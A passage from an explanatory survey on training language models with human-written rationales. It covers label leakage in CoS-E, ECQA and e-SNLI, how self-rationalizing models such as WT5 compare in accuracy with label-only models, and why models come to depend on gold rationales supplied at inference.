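Hase and colleagues count a rationale as leaking the label if an observer who reads only the rationale and the possible answers picks the right one. The leakage rate is the share of rationales that leak.

A rationale can give away the answer without containing it word for word. Sun and colleagues give the example "The common watching device at home is a tv set", which lets a reader pick "television" from the choices without seeing the question. The basketball rationale in the table mentions air, but a reader who had not seen the question might just as well choose "punctured" as "full of air".

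In e-SNLI, a stock phrase in the rationale alone can reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the rationale alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time.

Researchers have estimated the leakage rate in several ways, with very different results for CoS-E.

| How the estimate was made | CoS-E | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajani and colleagues counted rationales containing the correct answer | 58% (v1.0) | | |
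| Sun and colleagues asked workers whether the rationale leaks | 43.3% (v1.11) | 83.3% | |
| Sun and colleagues asked workers to guess the answer without the question | 43.0% (v1.11) | 78.0% | |
| Sun and colleagues sorted the development set themselves | 51.5% (v1.11) | | |
| Hase and colleagues had a T5 model guess the answer | about 85% (v1.0) | | about 97% |

The gap between 43% and 85% exists partly because people and models took different tests. Workers could answer "cannot tell", and a guess counted only if at least two of the three workers made it. The T5 model always had to choose, so some of its correct answers were lucky guesses. With three choices, a random guess is right a third of the time. If the model guessed at random whenever a rationale gave no clue, a score of 85% would mean about 78% of the rationales leaked the answer.

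The larger reason is probably that the two teams used different versions of the dataset. v1.11 contains many sentences like "Rivers flow trough valleys", which cannot leak the answer. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith ran the same test of rationale-only models on both versions. Accuracy was about 85% on v1.0, which matches the estimate of Hase and colleagues, but only about 69% on v1.11. After correcting for lucky guesses among five choices, 69% accuracy corresponds to a leakage rate of about 61%, which is still above the 43% that workers achieved but much closer to it.

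Some of the remaining difference may come from training, since a model trained on thousands of CoS-E rationales can learn habits of their writers that a worker who sees only a few would miss. But models do not find more leaks than people in every setting. Hase and colleagues compared their model's leakage judgements with their own on 600 rationales, some written by people and some by a model. The two agreed on 78%. In 87 cases the researchers guessed the answer and the model did not, and in 45 the reverse happened.

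A leakage rate therefore means little without the dataset version, the number of answer choices and the kind of observer. The observer model seems to matter less for e-SNLI, since two quite different models both guessed about 97% of the labels correctly.

### Why a good reason often points to its answer

The researchers who measured leakage do not treat it as a defect in itself. Hase and colleagues write that a leaking explanation is not necessarily a bad one, and Sun and colleagues consider it natural for an explanation to lead to the correct answer. Someone who explains why a monkey in the wild would be in Thailand can hardly avoid mentioning Thailand. Rationales in ECQA leak far more often than those in CoS-E, but readers still learn more from them.

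A rationale that leaks the right answer may look good to a reader even if it gives no reason for that answer, so Sun and colleagues asked their workers about leakage and background knowledge separately. "Discount shop retail shop" and the sentence about Mexican coffee both give away the answer, but only the second contains information about the world. A model given such rationales as input during training can also learn to copy the answer from them instead of reasoning about the question.

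Some helpful statements do not leak the answer. QuaRTz, a set of questions about how quantities relate, provides a piece of general knowledge with each question. One question asks whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and the knowledge provided is that a given volume of a denser substance weighs more. To use this, a reader has to know that feathers are less dense than bricks. General principles like this suit physical comparisons but are harder to write for questions such as where people keep their ferrets.

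### The order of sentences in ECQA

ECQA's rationales are more careful, but Sun and colleagues found that every one explains the correct option before the wrong ones. This order leaks the answer, because a model can pick the option that the first sentence is about without following the argument.

To test whether models do this, they trained T5 on the CommonsenseQA questions, with ECQA rationales added to 5% of them. They trained one set of models on rationales with the sentences in their original order and another on rationales with the sentences randomly shuffled. They then tested both sets with gold rationales in each order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

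| Order in training | Tested in original order | Tested after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.94 | 76.66 |
| Shuffled | 86.65 | 86.35 |

Shuffling lowered the accuracy of the first set of models by about 17 points. Some of this drop could come from damage to the text, for example when a pronoun ends up before the noun it refers to. But the models trained on shuffled rationales still answered 86.35% correctly with equally damaged text, so the damage explains only part of the drop. The rest suggests that the first set of models had learned to rely on the order.

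More training data at first made the problem worse. With rationales for 30% of the training questions, models trained on the original sentence order scored 97.46% on rationales in that order and 66.91% on shuffled ones. With rationales for every training question, they scored 76.33% on shuffled text, while a model trained on shuffled rationales scored 96.56%. Sun and colleagues recommend shuffling the sentences before training on ECQA. Shuffling removes the clue in the order, but the rationales still state which option is right, and a model can learn to look for that statement.

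## Training a model to write the rationale along with its answer

The most direct way to use a human-written rationale is to train a model to produce it. When Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI in 2018, they also trained a network to produce both the label and the worker's explanation. Such a model needs human-written rationales only during training, because it generates its own at inference.

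### A loss with two parts

Camburu and colleagues built on InferSent, a network for natural language inference. InferSent converts the premise and the hypothesis into two lists of numbers and joins these, with their differences and products, into one longer list. A classifier uses the longer list to assign a probability to each of the three labels. Camburu and colleagues added a decoder, a component that takes the same list and generates a rationale one word at a time.

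The decoder receives a label as its first word and generates a rationale for that label. During training this is the correct label, and at inference it is the one the classifier predicts, so when the classifier is wrong, the rationale may support the wrong label. In one test pair, three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods are posing for a picture. The network predicted "neutral" instead of "entailment" and wrote that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean the men are posing. This supports "neutral" well enough, but only because it omits that the men are facing the camera.

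Training minimizes a weighted sum:

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × rationale loss

The label loss is −log p(correct label | I). The rationale loss is the sum of −log p(word) over the words of the gold rationale, where each word's probability depends on the input, the label and the words before it. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

The weight is there because the rationale loss has many terms and the label loss has one. The network's perplexity on the test-set rationales was 10.58, so its average loss per word was ln 10.58, or about 2.4. An e-SNLI rationale has about 12 words, so its total loss is around 28. Even a network that guesses the label at random has a label loss of only ln 3, or about 1.1. The classifier and the decoder share the part of the network that reads the sentences, so without a suitable weight the rationale loss could dominate what that part learns.

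Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on held-out data. By the rough figures above, the rationale loss still contributes far more to the total loss (0.4 × 28, or about 11) than the label loss does (0.6 × 1.1, or about 0.7). Equal contributions would need an α of about 0.96. However, the size of a loss does not determine how strongly it affects the shared parameters. Because Camburu and colleagues chose α by label accuracy, they did not tune this network to write good rationales.

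### Turning the task into text

Two years later, Narang and colleagues did without the separate classifier and decoder. Their model, WT5 (short for "Why, T5?"), is a fine-tuned version of T5, which writes its labels as text. To train it to explain, they put "explain" at the start of the input and added "explanation:" and the rationale to the end of the target.

The table shows the hamburger question in this format, as Wiegreffe and colleagues later used it. The prefix "cos_e" identifies the task for the model.

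| Kind of training pair | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| With a rationale | explain cos_e question: While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do? choice: have fun choice: tasty choice: indigestion | have fun explanation: Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. |
| Label only | cos_e question: While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do? choice: have fun choice: tasty choice: indigestion | have fun |

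One model can train on both kinds of pair. At inference, "explain" then works as a switch that turns the rationale on.

This method needs no special loss. Training raises the probability of the whole target, and the words "have fun" count as much as any other two words in it. Hase and colleagues, who also used T5, kept the label and the rationale as separate outputs with an explicit weight, α. They tried values from 0.3 to 0.8 and chose 0.5 for both e-SNLI and CoS-E.

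The largest WT5, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier system. On CoS-E it scored 82.7%, one point below the best earlier system. A model can therefore write rationales and still be among the most accurate. Finding out whether the rationales contributed anything requires comparing the same model with and without them.

### Answer first or rationale first

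WT5 and the first network of Camburu and colleagues are both answer-first. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint probability of an answer and a rationale:

answer-first: p(O, R | I) = p(O | I) × p(R | I, O)

rationale-first: p(O, R | I) = p(R | I) × p(O | I, R)

A model that had learned the joint distribution of answers and rationales perfectly would give each pair the same probability in either order. In practice the order matters because the model generates text from left to right. With greedy decoding, the usual method in these experiments, it picks the most probable next token at each step and never revises earlier ones.

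An answer-first model generates "have fun" from p(O | I) alone, before it writes the rationale, so cutting off the output after the answer would not change the answer. In a rationale-first model, the answer also depends on the rationale. If such a model first writes that greasy food can upset the stomach, it may then answer "indigestion", even if it would have answered "have fun" from the question alone.

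Beam search is the one exception. It keeps several candidate outputs and compares their total probabilities, so it can select an answer because the accompanying rationale has a high probability. Narang and colleagues used beam search in one of their transfer experiments.

With greedy decoding, a rationale can therefore improve an answer-first model only through training. Learning to write rationales about friends, food and good times changes the parameters that the model also uses to compute p(O | I). If this change helps the model recognize why people share meals with friends, its answers may improve even when it writes no rationale.

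Camburu and colleagues also built a rationale-first system, but it was a pipeline whose second network read only the rationale, so it computed p(R | I) × p(O | R). Its results therefore reflect both the effect of writing the rationale first and the effect of hiding the two input sentences from the network that chooses the label.

### Whether accuracy improved

Over five training runs, InferSent's accuracy on e-SNLI averaged 84.01% when trained without rationales and 83.96% when trained to write them as well. The difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The pipeline reached 81.71%.

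The pipeline wrote better rationales, however. Camburu and colleagues graded the output for the first 100 test pairs by hand and found 64.27% of the pipeline's rationales correct. The answer-first network scored 34.68% on the 80 pairs it had labelled correctly. The order of answer and rationale doesn't explain the whole gap. The pipeline also had an attention mechanism that let it look back at individual words of both sentences, and a version without attention scored 49.8%, so attention accounts for about half of the gap. Camburu and colleagues also chose the pipeline's settings for rationale quality and the other network's settings for label accuracy.

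Later experiments repeated the comparison between answer-first models and models trained on labels alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment | Dataset | Labels only | Labels and rationales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues, InferSent | e-SNLI | 84.01 | 83.96 | −0.05 |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, T5-Base | e-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | −0.14 |
| Hase and colleagues, T5-Base | e-SNLI | 91.01 | 91.20 | +0.19 |
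| Wiegreffe and colleagues, T5-Base | CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16 | 64.84 | −4.32 |
| Hase and colleagues, T5-Base | CoS-E v1.0 | 68.84 | 68.95 | +0.11 |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, T5-Base | CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75 | 55.61 | −6.14 |

On e-SNLI the rationales made practically no difference. On CoS-E v1.0 the two teams got conflicting results, although they used the same data and the same size of T5. Chance could explain some of this conflict, because the validation set has only 950 questions and the drop of 4.32 points is about twice its standard error. The drop on v1.11 is about three times its standard error, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

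The methods also differed. Wiegreffe and colleagues' model wrote the answer and the rationale as one string. Hase and colleagues' model produced them in separate passes, and its answer was the choice with the highest probability. Hase and colleagues also tuned α for accuracy and kept the best of five training runs. Any of these choices could have protected the accuracy of the answers.

Rancourt and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Self-Rationalizing Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, found the same pattern as Wiegreffe and colleagues. They fine-tuned T5-Base models on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E to produce the label alone, the label with highlighted words, or the label with a free-text rationale. On both versions of CoS-E, accuracy was highest with the label alone, lower with free text and lowest with highlights. On e-SNLI the differences were very small. Because Rancourt and colleagues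 used Wiegreffe and colleagues' training settings, their result confirms the drop in accuracy but doesn't show whether other settings would avoid it.

Hase and colleagues tested four designs, including two that feed generated rationales back in as input, and none changed accuracy significantly. They also trained models to fill in missing words in human rationales, purely to raise accuracy, and found no significant gain. They consider the lack of a loss encouraging, since it means a model can explain itself without losing accuracy. But their margin of error on CoS-E was about three points either way, so they could have missed a modest gain or loss.

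### Why learning to explain might change so little

Hase and Bansal call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that learning to explain leaves accuracy unchanged. In principle, extra targets can teach a model a great deal, as they show with a simple regression. A student estimates θ in y = θx from noisy data. If the noise has variance σ² and the student's prior belief about θ is a normal distribution around zero with variance τ², the most probable value is

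θ = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + σ²/τ²)

A teacher now adds a copy of the first data point with a made-up value y′. This adds x₁y′ to the upper sum, so if x₁ is not zero, the teacher can choose a y′ that produces any θ.

Hase and Bansal add that neural language models would need a more serious analysis. One difference is that the regression has a single parameter shared by every target, while T5-Base has 220 million parameters. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a model this large could learn to answer and to imitate rationales equally well without using the same information for both. The rationale loss would then fall while the answers stayed the same. This would also be concerning, because the rationale would have no connection to the decision it is supposed to explain. Later experiments test this possibility directly.

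Some evidence suggests that rationales change what a model learns. Rancourt and colleagues compared which training examples lay closest to each validation question in different models' internal representations. On CoS-E v1.0, the model trained on labels alone and the model trained on labels with highlights shared 86% of these neighbours, but their overlap with the model trained on free text was about 20%. The effect was not consistent, since all the overlaps on v1.11 were between 63% and 77%. On v1.0, where the effect was large, the free-text model was less accurate.

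Camburu and colleagues found a small benefit outside the original task. They used the sentence representations from their trained network, unchanged, as input to simple classifiers for ten other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. Compared with plain InferSent, training on rationales gave significantly better results on four tasks and worse on one. A control network trained to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of a rationale did better on two tasks and worse on six. The benefit therefore came from the rationales and not just from practice in writing sentences, though most of the gains were under one point.

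Models may have little left to learn on e-SNLI. Narang and colleagues put human accuracy on the task at 89.0%, which T5-Base exceeds without rationales. Explaining the task will not remove remaining errors that come from disputed labels. CommonsenseQA leaves more room for improvement, since Narang and colleagues themselves correctly answered 80.4% of the questions they tried. But its CoS-E rationales are weak, and Sun and colleagues found that few of them add background knowledge.

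Better rationales for CommonsenseQA seem to avoid the loss. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six models on the ECQA rationales that explain the correct option. With the full training set of 7,598 questions, accuracy changed by less than one point in every model. Their training method may also have helped, because it included each question twice, once with the rationale and once with the label alone. In early trials, this worked better than training only on the version with the rationale, which they suspect makes models overfit to writing rationales.

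An answer-first model can also lower its rationale loss by learning phrases instead of facts, because inserting the answer it has already written into a template will match many gold rationales fairly well. One such template in CoS-E v1.0 says that the answer is the only thing of its kind that fits. Rancourt and colleagues found it in 4.2% of the training rationales but in 46.3% of those their model wrote. Asked where a man would install air conditioning to watch the game, Wiegreffe and colleagues' model wrote that "a house is the only place that would have air conditioning". This is false, and filling in the template requires no knowledge of air conditioning.

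Hase and colleagues similarly suspect that models learn mainly how human rationales give away the label, and little of their other content. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the experiments do not show which are. The design itself is probably not the main obstacle, because smaller models have become more accurate when trained to generate rationales written by large language models.

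### How few rationales a model needs

Narang and colleagues trained the largest WT5 on data with all the labels but only a small fraction of the rationales. On e-SNLI, accuracy stayed about the same as they reduced the number of rationales from about 550,000 to 100. Word overlap with the gold rationales fell gradually, but with 100 rationales it was still higher than the best result of Camburu and colleagues, who had trained on all of them.

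On CoS-E, neither accuracy nor word overlap fell. Narang and colleagues read the rationales from the model trained on 100 examples and judged them about as good as those from the model trained on the full set. This is a low standard, since raters had rejected most of the full-set model's rationales.

WT5 needed far more annotated examples to learn to produce highlights than to write free-text rationales. On film reviews, it learned to copy out the relevant passages reasonably well from 1,000 annotated reviews but almost completely failed with 100. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, 10,000 annotated examples were enough, but with fewer, the model's highlights matched none of the human ones. A free-text rationale is a single sentence of a kind T5 has often seen, whereas highlighting requires it to copy several exact passages from a long text.

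One hundred rationales mainly teach a model what an explanation looks like and where to put it. They are too few to teach it much about everyday life or the meaning of sentences, so that knowledge, like the grammar, comes from its earlier training. Adding rationales to a new dataset therefore takes little work. This may also help explain the accuracy results, since a model that can learn to write rationales from so few examples doesn't need to change much about how it answers.

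### Rationales and misleading clues

Training on rationales might lead a model to answer for better reasons, even if its average accuracy stays the same. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" in a hypothesis suggests a contradiction whatever the premise says, but the gold rationale usually explains how the two sentences conflict. Learning to write such rationales could lead the model to attend to the conflict.

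Ross and colleagues tested this with two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. All the models wrote the answer before the rationale. For natural language inference, the team used training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained each model five times per setting.

They first searched the training data for clues that predict a label more often than expected by chance, and found 3,496 in SNLI. The strongest was high word overlap between the two sentences, which suggests entailment. They then collected a "hard" subset of 333 test pairs in which such clues point to the wrong label. The table shows how training on rationales changed accuracy on this subset, in percentage points. A dash means no clear change.

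| Model | 1,000 training examples | 50,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| BART-Base | +1.4 | −2.3 |
| T5-Base | – | −2.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | +3.6 | −1.4 |
| BART-Large | +2.0 | – |
| T5-Large | – | – |
| GPT-2 Large | +3.6 | −2.0 |

Rationales tended to help when training data was scarce and to hurt when it was plentiful. Within each family, they generally helped the larger model more or hurt it less. The changes are modest, since two points on this subset is about seven pairs.

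Results on other tests were less consistent. HANS is a set of sentence pairs written to detect models that rely on surface features such as word overlap. Rationales raised GPT-2 Large's score on HANS by 2.1 to 3.4 points at every training size, but they lowered T5-Base's score by 4.6 points with 1,000 examples. On CommonsenseQA, where Ross and colleagues found only 43 misleading clues, the effects were mixed and mostly no larger than the uncertainty.

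With 1,000 examples, rationales also raised ordinary test accuracy in several models, by up to 1.4 points on SNLI and by 3.4 points for T5-Base on CommonsenseQA. These gains mostly disappeared with the larger training sets, as one would expect if models can learn the same things from enough labelled examples as they learn from rationales.

To test whether the content of the rationales mattered, Ross and colleagues trained BART-Large on 1,000 SNLI examples with the rationales shuffled, so that each example came with a rationale written for another. Correct rationales had raised accuracy on the hard subset by 2.0 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. So the benefit did not come just from giving the model more to write.

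The effect also depended on what the rationale explained. With 1,000 ECQA questions, rationales for the correct option raised BART-Large's accuracy by 2.2 points from a baseline of 48.3%. Rationales about why the other options are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and rationales that covered both lowered it by 2.3. The last two kinds are about twice as long, but accuracy still fell when they were shortened. Ross and colleagues suggest that a rationale helps more when it stays close to the subject of the correct answer. On this evidence, the extra detail that makes ECQA's rationales more informative for people can make them worse training targets.

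### Transfer to other datasets

If a model learns to explain in general, rather than to imitate one dataset, its rationales should stay correct on new data. Camburu and colleagues' answer-first network did poorly on this test. They applied it without further training to MultiNLI, which covers many kinds of speech and writing, whereas SNLI consists of image captions. The network's accuracy was 57.16%, against 57% for plain InferSent. Among the pairs it labelled correctly, only 1.92% of its rationales were right, and most were nonsense or off the subject. On SICK-E, whose sentences are closer to those in SNLI, 30.64% were right.

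WT5 did much better. Narang and colleagues trained its largest version on e-SNLI with rationales and on MultiNLI with labels alone, then had it explain its MultiNLI answers. Raters accepted 82% of the rationales. This test was easier than the earlier one, because the model had already seen labeled MultiNLI examples and the raters only had to decide whether a rationale supported the label. But the gap is so wide that T5's much larger size and its pretraining on web text must have contributed.

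Transfer from e-SNLI to CoS-E, a different task, was less reliable. It worked only after Narang and colleagues made the two formats look alike, for example by labelling each CoS-E question as a "premise". Some of the resulting rationales were good, while others were true but incomplete, such as "A bass fiddle is an instrument" as the reason for looking for one in a music store.

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of transfer. They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose rationales come from GPT-3. They then tested the models on 19 datasets not used in this fine-tuning: nine for natural language inference, six for checking claims against evidence, and four for finding invented statements in machine-written summaries.

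The table compares four of the models on F1 and acceptability, both scored from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that a model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label. The F1 figures are averages over labels and datasets. A separate T5 model, trained on human judgements of rationales, produced the acceptability scores.

| Model and training data | F1, inference | F1, fact-checking | F1, summaries | F1, all 19 | Acceptability, all 19 |
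|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, all of e-SNLI | 58.4 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| T5-Large, all of e-FEVER | 55.7 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 19.1 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 e-SNLI examples per label | 55.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 30.3 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 e-FEVER examples per label | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 30.7 |

The model that predicted labels most accurately was trained on fewer than 400 examples. Small training sets were also enough for the rationales. Crowd workers rated rationales from 13 models on a scale from 0 to 1, and T5-Large scored 0.679 with 64 e-SNLI examples per label and 0.678 with the whole dataset. OLMo scored worse with more data, falling from 0.643 with 128 examples per label to 0.408 with all of e-SNLI, possibly because so much training on short captions made it lose more general abilities.

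Rationales were worse for longer texts. For T5-Large trained on e-SNLI, Acceptability averaged 44.4 on inference, 28.9 on fact-checking and 19.6 on summaries, whose source documents usually run to more than 300 words. The e-SNLI rationales each explain a pair of short sentences, so training on them doesn't teach a model to find the relevant passage in an article.

Yang and colleagues also report that models that predict labels more accurately tend to write better rationales. Their method makes this result likely, because they computed Acceptability with the correct label, so a rationale for a wrong answer would score badly even if it fit the model's own choice well. The human ratings don't have this problem because they cover only correct answers, but that means they don't show what the rationales are like when the model is wrong. Every model in the experiment learned to write rationales,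 so the results can't show whether doing so made the labels more accurate on new data.

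## Feeding rationales in as input, and why the human ones are missing at inference

Training a model to write rationales mostly left its accuracy unchanged. Giving a model rationales as input has a much larger effect, such as the 21-point accuracy gain on CoS-E. But that gain came from human-written rationales, which are not available at inference. Rajani and colleagues faced this problem in the paper that introduced CoS-E, where they tested one classifier with no rationales, with human ones, and with ones from a language model.

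### The CoS-E experiment

The classifier was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model that processes text but does not generate it. For each question, Rajani and colleagues built three texts, each containing the question, the rationale if there was one, and one of the three answer choices. BERT scored each text, and the choice in the highest-scoring text became its answer.

The generated rationales came from a two-phase method called Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE). Rajani and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, on CoS-E. They trained it to generate the worker's rationale from the question, the choices and the words "commonsense says". The input did not include the correct answer, so GPT could also generate rationales for new questions. They then used GPT to generate a rationale of up to 20 tokens for every training and development question,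 and trained BERT on the questions with these rationales attached.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 950 development questions of the first version.

| Rationales in training | Rationales at inference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.8 |
| Gold | None | 65.5 |
| Generated (CAGE) | Generated (CAGE) | 72.6 |
| Gold | Gold | 89.8 |

The last row is the oracle setting, which also provides gold rationales at inference and raised accuracy by 26.0 points. CAGE raised it by 8.8 points, about 34% of the oracle gain. Using gold rationales only in training produced less than 7% of that gain, or about 16 more correct answers, which could be due to chance.

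On the test set, CAGE scored 64.7%, ten points above the best published model. This was the paper's main result, but it overstates the rationales' contribution because the earlier model was a fine-tuned GPT rather than BERT. The 8.8-point gain on the development set is a better measure because it compares the same classifier with and without rationales.

CAGE's rationales mentioned at least one of the answer choices in 43% of cases, and only 21% of those rationales mentioned the choice that BERT picked, so CAGE did not work simply by naming the answer.

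Rajani and colleagues also varied what BERT received in the oracle setting. With the question and the highlighted words, BERT scored 70.0%, so the workers' sentences helped far more than highlighting the relevant words did. With only rationales that shared no word with any answer choice, which were 23% of the total, it scored 67.6%, 3.8 points above the baseline. If the other questions stayed in the test without a rationale, the gain on the questions with these rationales was about 16 points. Gold rationales therefore seem to help even when they don't name a choice, but the size of this benefit is uncertain.

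A classifier that relies on rationales is also easy to mislead. Rajani and colleagues replaced the rationales for 50 questions with misleading ones. For a question about what buying products can lead to if a couple has financial problems, the new rationale was "buying more will alleviate stress". Accuracy on the 50 questions fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% that BERT reached without rationales.

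### A harder test reverses the result

The five-choice version of CommonsenseQA, v1.11, came out shortly before Rajani and colleagues finished their paper. On its test set, BERT scored 56.7% without rationales and 55.7% with CAGE. The best result, 58.2%, came from training on gold rationales and testing without any.

Rajani and colleagues found no obvious fault in the generated rationales. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT still didn't pick the correct choice, "dresser drawers". They concluded that attaching a rationale to the question may not be enough when the choices are close in meaning, and that a classifier may need more explicit guidance towards the relevant part. The training data could also be part of the problem, since the v1.11 rationales GPT learned from include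 hundreds of copies of "Rivers flow trough valleys".

The method did not transfer to other tasks either. Rajani and colleagues had GPT write rationales for two datasets about what happens next in a video or a story. Adding these rationales to BERT's input lowered its accuracy from 84.2% to 83.6% on one dataset and from 89.8% to 89.5% on the other. One rationale, for a story about a man who makes his own pickles, said that "pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar".

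### Why gold rationales are unavailable in use

A deployed model receives questions that nobody has answered yet. To write a gold rationale for one, a person has to find the answer and then explain it, which takes at least as much work as labeling the question. People usually build such a model so that they don't have to answer every question themselves, and writing rationales for it would defeat that purpose.

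On CommonsenseQA, asking a person for the answer would probably be more accurate than asking them for a rationale and having a model work out the answer from it. People answered 95.3% of the test questions correctly, while BERT with gold rationales answered 89.8% of the development questions correctly. The comparison is inexact because the two sets of questions differ.

Hase and Bansal warn that if a rationale gives away the label, a researcher may mistake the work of a human labeller for an improvement in the model. In an extreme case, if every rationale read "The answer is" followed by the correct choice, accuracy would approach 100%, but only because a person had answered every question. Oracle results measure how much a model can benefit from gold rationales, so they don't show how well it would do on its own.

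Hase and Bansal make an exception for interactive systems, where a person is already paying attention and checking the results. They cite software agents that learn new tasks from a person's comments, and a tool that outlines objects in images using verbal hints. A user can point out that the tool has missed part of an object without outlining it by hand, so commenting can take less effort than giving the full answer.

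A fully automated system can't have people write rationales at inference. Researchers can either use human-written rationales only in training or find a substitute at inference, such as retrieving existing rationales or having a model write new ones.

### Learning to depend on rationales

Training a model on gold rationales might give it knowledge that it retains when the rationales are missing at inference. Rajani and colleagues saw small gains from using rationales only in training, which suggests that it does, but later experiments found the opposite.

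Sun and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Base on the five-choice questions with different amounts of gold rationales. For ECQA, they used the version with shuffled sentences. The table shows accuracy on the development set, with and without gold rationales from the same dataset at inference.

| Rationales in training | Accuracy without rationales | Accuracy with gold rationales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.00 | 46.11 (CoS-E), 54.95 (ECQA) |
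| CoS-E, 30% of questions | 53.12 | 77.43 |
| CoS-E, all questions | 48.24 | 78.46 |
| ECQA, 30% of questions | 52.85 | 95.52 |
| ECQA, all questions | 38.08 | 96.56 |

The model trained on every CoS-E rationale scored 78.46% when given rationales at inference and 48.24% without them, nearly nine points below a model that had never seen any. With ECQA, that gap was about 19 points. In training, the rationale was always present and often gave away the answer, so the model could reduce its errors by relying on it instead of the question. This would also explain why the gap was larger with ECQA, whose rationales give away the answer more often.

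Training on a mixture prevented most of the damage. Models trained with rationales for 30% of the questions still scored about 53% when tested without rationales, and they used gold rationales almost as well as models trained with rationales for every question. But no amount of rationales in training raised accuracy above 57.00% when the models were tested without them, so these results give no evidence that the models retained useful knowledge from the rationales.

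Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, found the same dependence. Gold rationales raised T5-Base's accuracy from 69.5% to 87.8% on the first version of CoS-E and from 57.2% to 98.9% on ECQA. When they removed the rationales at inference, the models trained on them did worse than the baseline. Varying the amount of training data from 10% to 100% made little difference to a model trained to read rationales. They conclude that the training teaches the model to use rationales when it has them, rather than adding the knowledge in the rationales to the model.

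It is unclear why BERT gained slightly from rationales supplied only during training while T5 lost so much. BERT's gain on the development set may have been due to chance. The designs also differ, since BERT scored each choice separately and T5 wrote its answer as text.

The top row of the table shows that a model has to learn to read rationales. The model trained without them lost about 11 points of accuracy when given CoS-E rationales at inference, and about two when given ECQA rationales. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, ECQA rationales helped even a model that hadn't been trained on rationales, perhaps because the input format introduced each one with the word "because".

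### Leaked answers and useful knowledge

Sun and colleagues sorted the CoS-E development set by whether each rationale gives away the answer and whether it adds background knowledge, so they could see which rationales produced the gain. All three models in the table received CoS-E rationales at inference, but they differ in how many of their training questions came with one.

| Type of rationale | Questions | None in training | 5% in training | All in training |
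|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no leak | 59 | 40.68 | 59.89 | 71.19 |
| Knowledge and leak | 82 | 46.34 | 87.40 | 97.56 |
| Leak, no knowledge | 547 | 46.80 | 89.03 | 96.34 |
| Neither | 533 | 45.97 | 54.72 | 57.97 |

The fully trained model correctly answered nearly all the questions whose rationales leaked the answer, whether or not those rationales also contained knowledge. On questions whose rationales neither leaked the answer nor contained knowledge, it scored 57.97%, about the same as a model given only the question.

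These figures can be used to estimate how much of the gain came from leaks. The fully trained model answered 958 of the 1,221 questions correctly, against 696 for the model that was neither trained on rationales nor given them. Sun and colleagues don't report the second model's accuracy on each of the four groups, but if it was the same on all of them, about 248 of the 262 additional correct answers (95%) came from questions with leaking rationales. Only about eight came from the 59 questions whose rationales added knowledge without leaking the answer.

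The abstract of Sun and colleagues' paper gives a more favourable figure, a 47.22% improvement on CoS-E from including 5% of the rationales in training, after controlling for leaks. This is the relative increase from 40.68% to 59.89%, an absolute gain of 19.21 points. The gain was measured on the 59 questions in the top row, where the number of correct answers rose from 24 to about 35. The result varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.24 points, or about three questions.

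The baseline also makes the gain look larger. Sun and colleagues describe 40.68% as the accuracy "without rationales", but the model received rationales at inference. Its four scores, weighted by the number of questions, average exactly 46.11%, the accuracy it reached with CoS-E rationales in its input. It had not been trained to use them, and they lowered its accuracy from 57.00% to 46.11%. In an earlier version of the paper, Sun and colleagues wrote that they exempted this model from comparison for that reason, even though they had just used it as the baseline. The published version omits this remark.

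A fairer baseline would be the ordinary model's score on the same 59 questions without rationales. If that score was close to the model's overall average of 57.00%, using 5% of the rationales raised it by about three points, and using all of them raised it by about 14. The 14-point gain suggests that knowledge helps a model that has had enough training in reading it, although 59 questions are too few to estimate by how much.

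The abstract's figure for ECQA, 57.14%, is the relative increase in accuracy from 54.95% to 86.35%, again measured against a model with no training in reading rationales. The figure covers the whole development set, and people judged that most ECQA rationales give away the answer.

QuaRTz provides a larger test, and its general statements do not leak the answer. On its 783 test questions, T5 scored 70.88% without the statements and 81.51% when it had them in both training and inference. This gain of more than ten points came from knowledge alone, which is strong evidence that leaks are not the only reason rationales help.

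With statements for only 5% of the training questions, however, the model scored 67.86%, below the baseline. With 30%, it scored 71.51%. Copying a leaked answer is probably easier to learn than applying a general principle to a particular case. QuaRTz is also smaller than CoS-E, so 5% of its training set is only about 135 questions, rather than nearly 500. The model came to depend on the statements here too, and after training on all of them it scored 64.67% without them.

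### Generated rationales as a replacement

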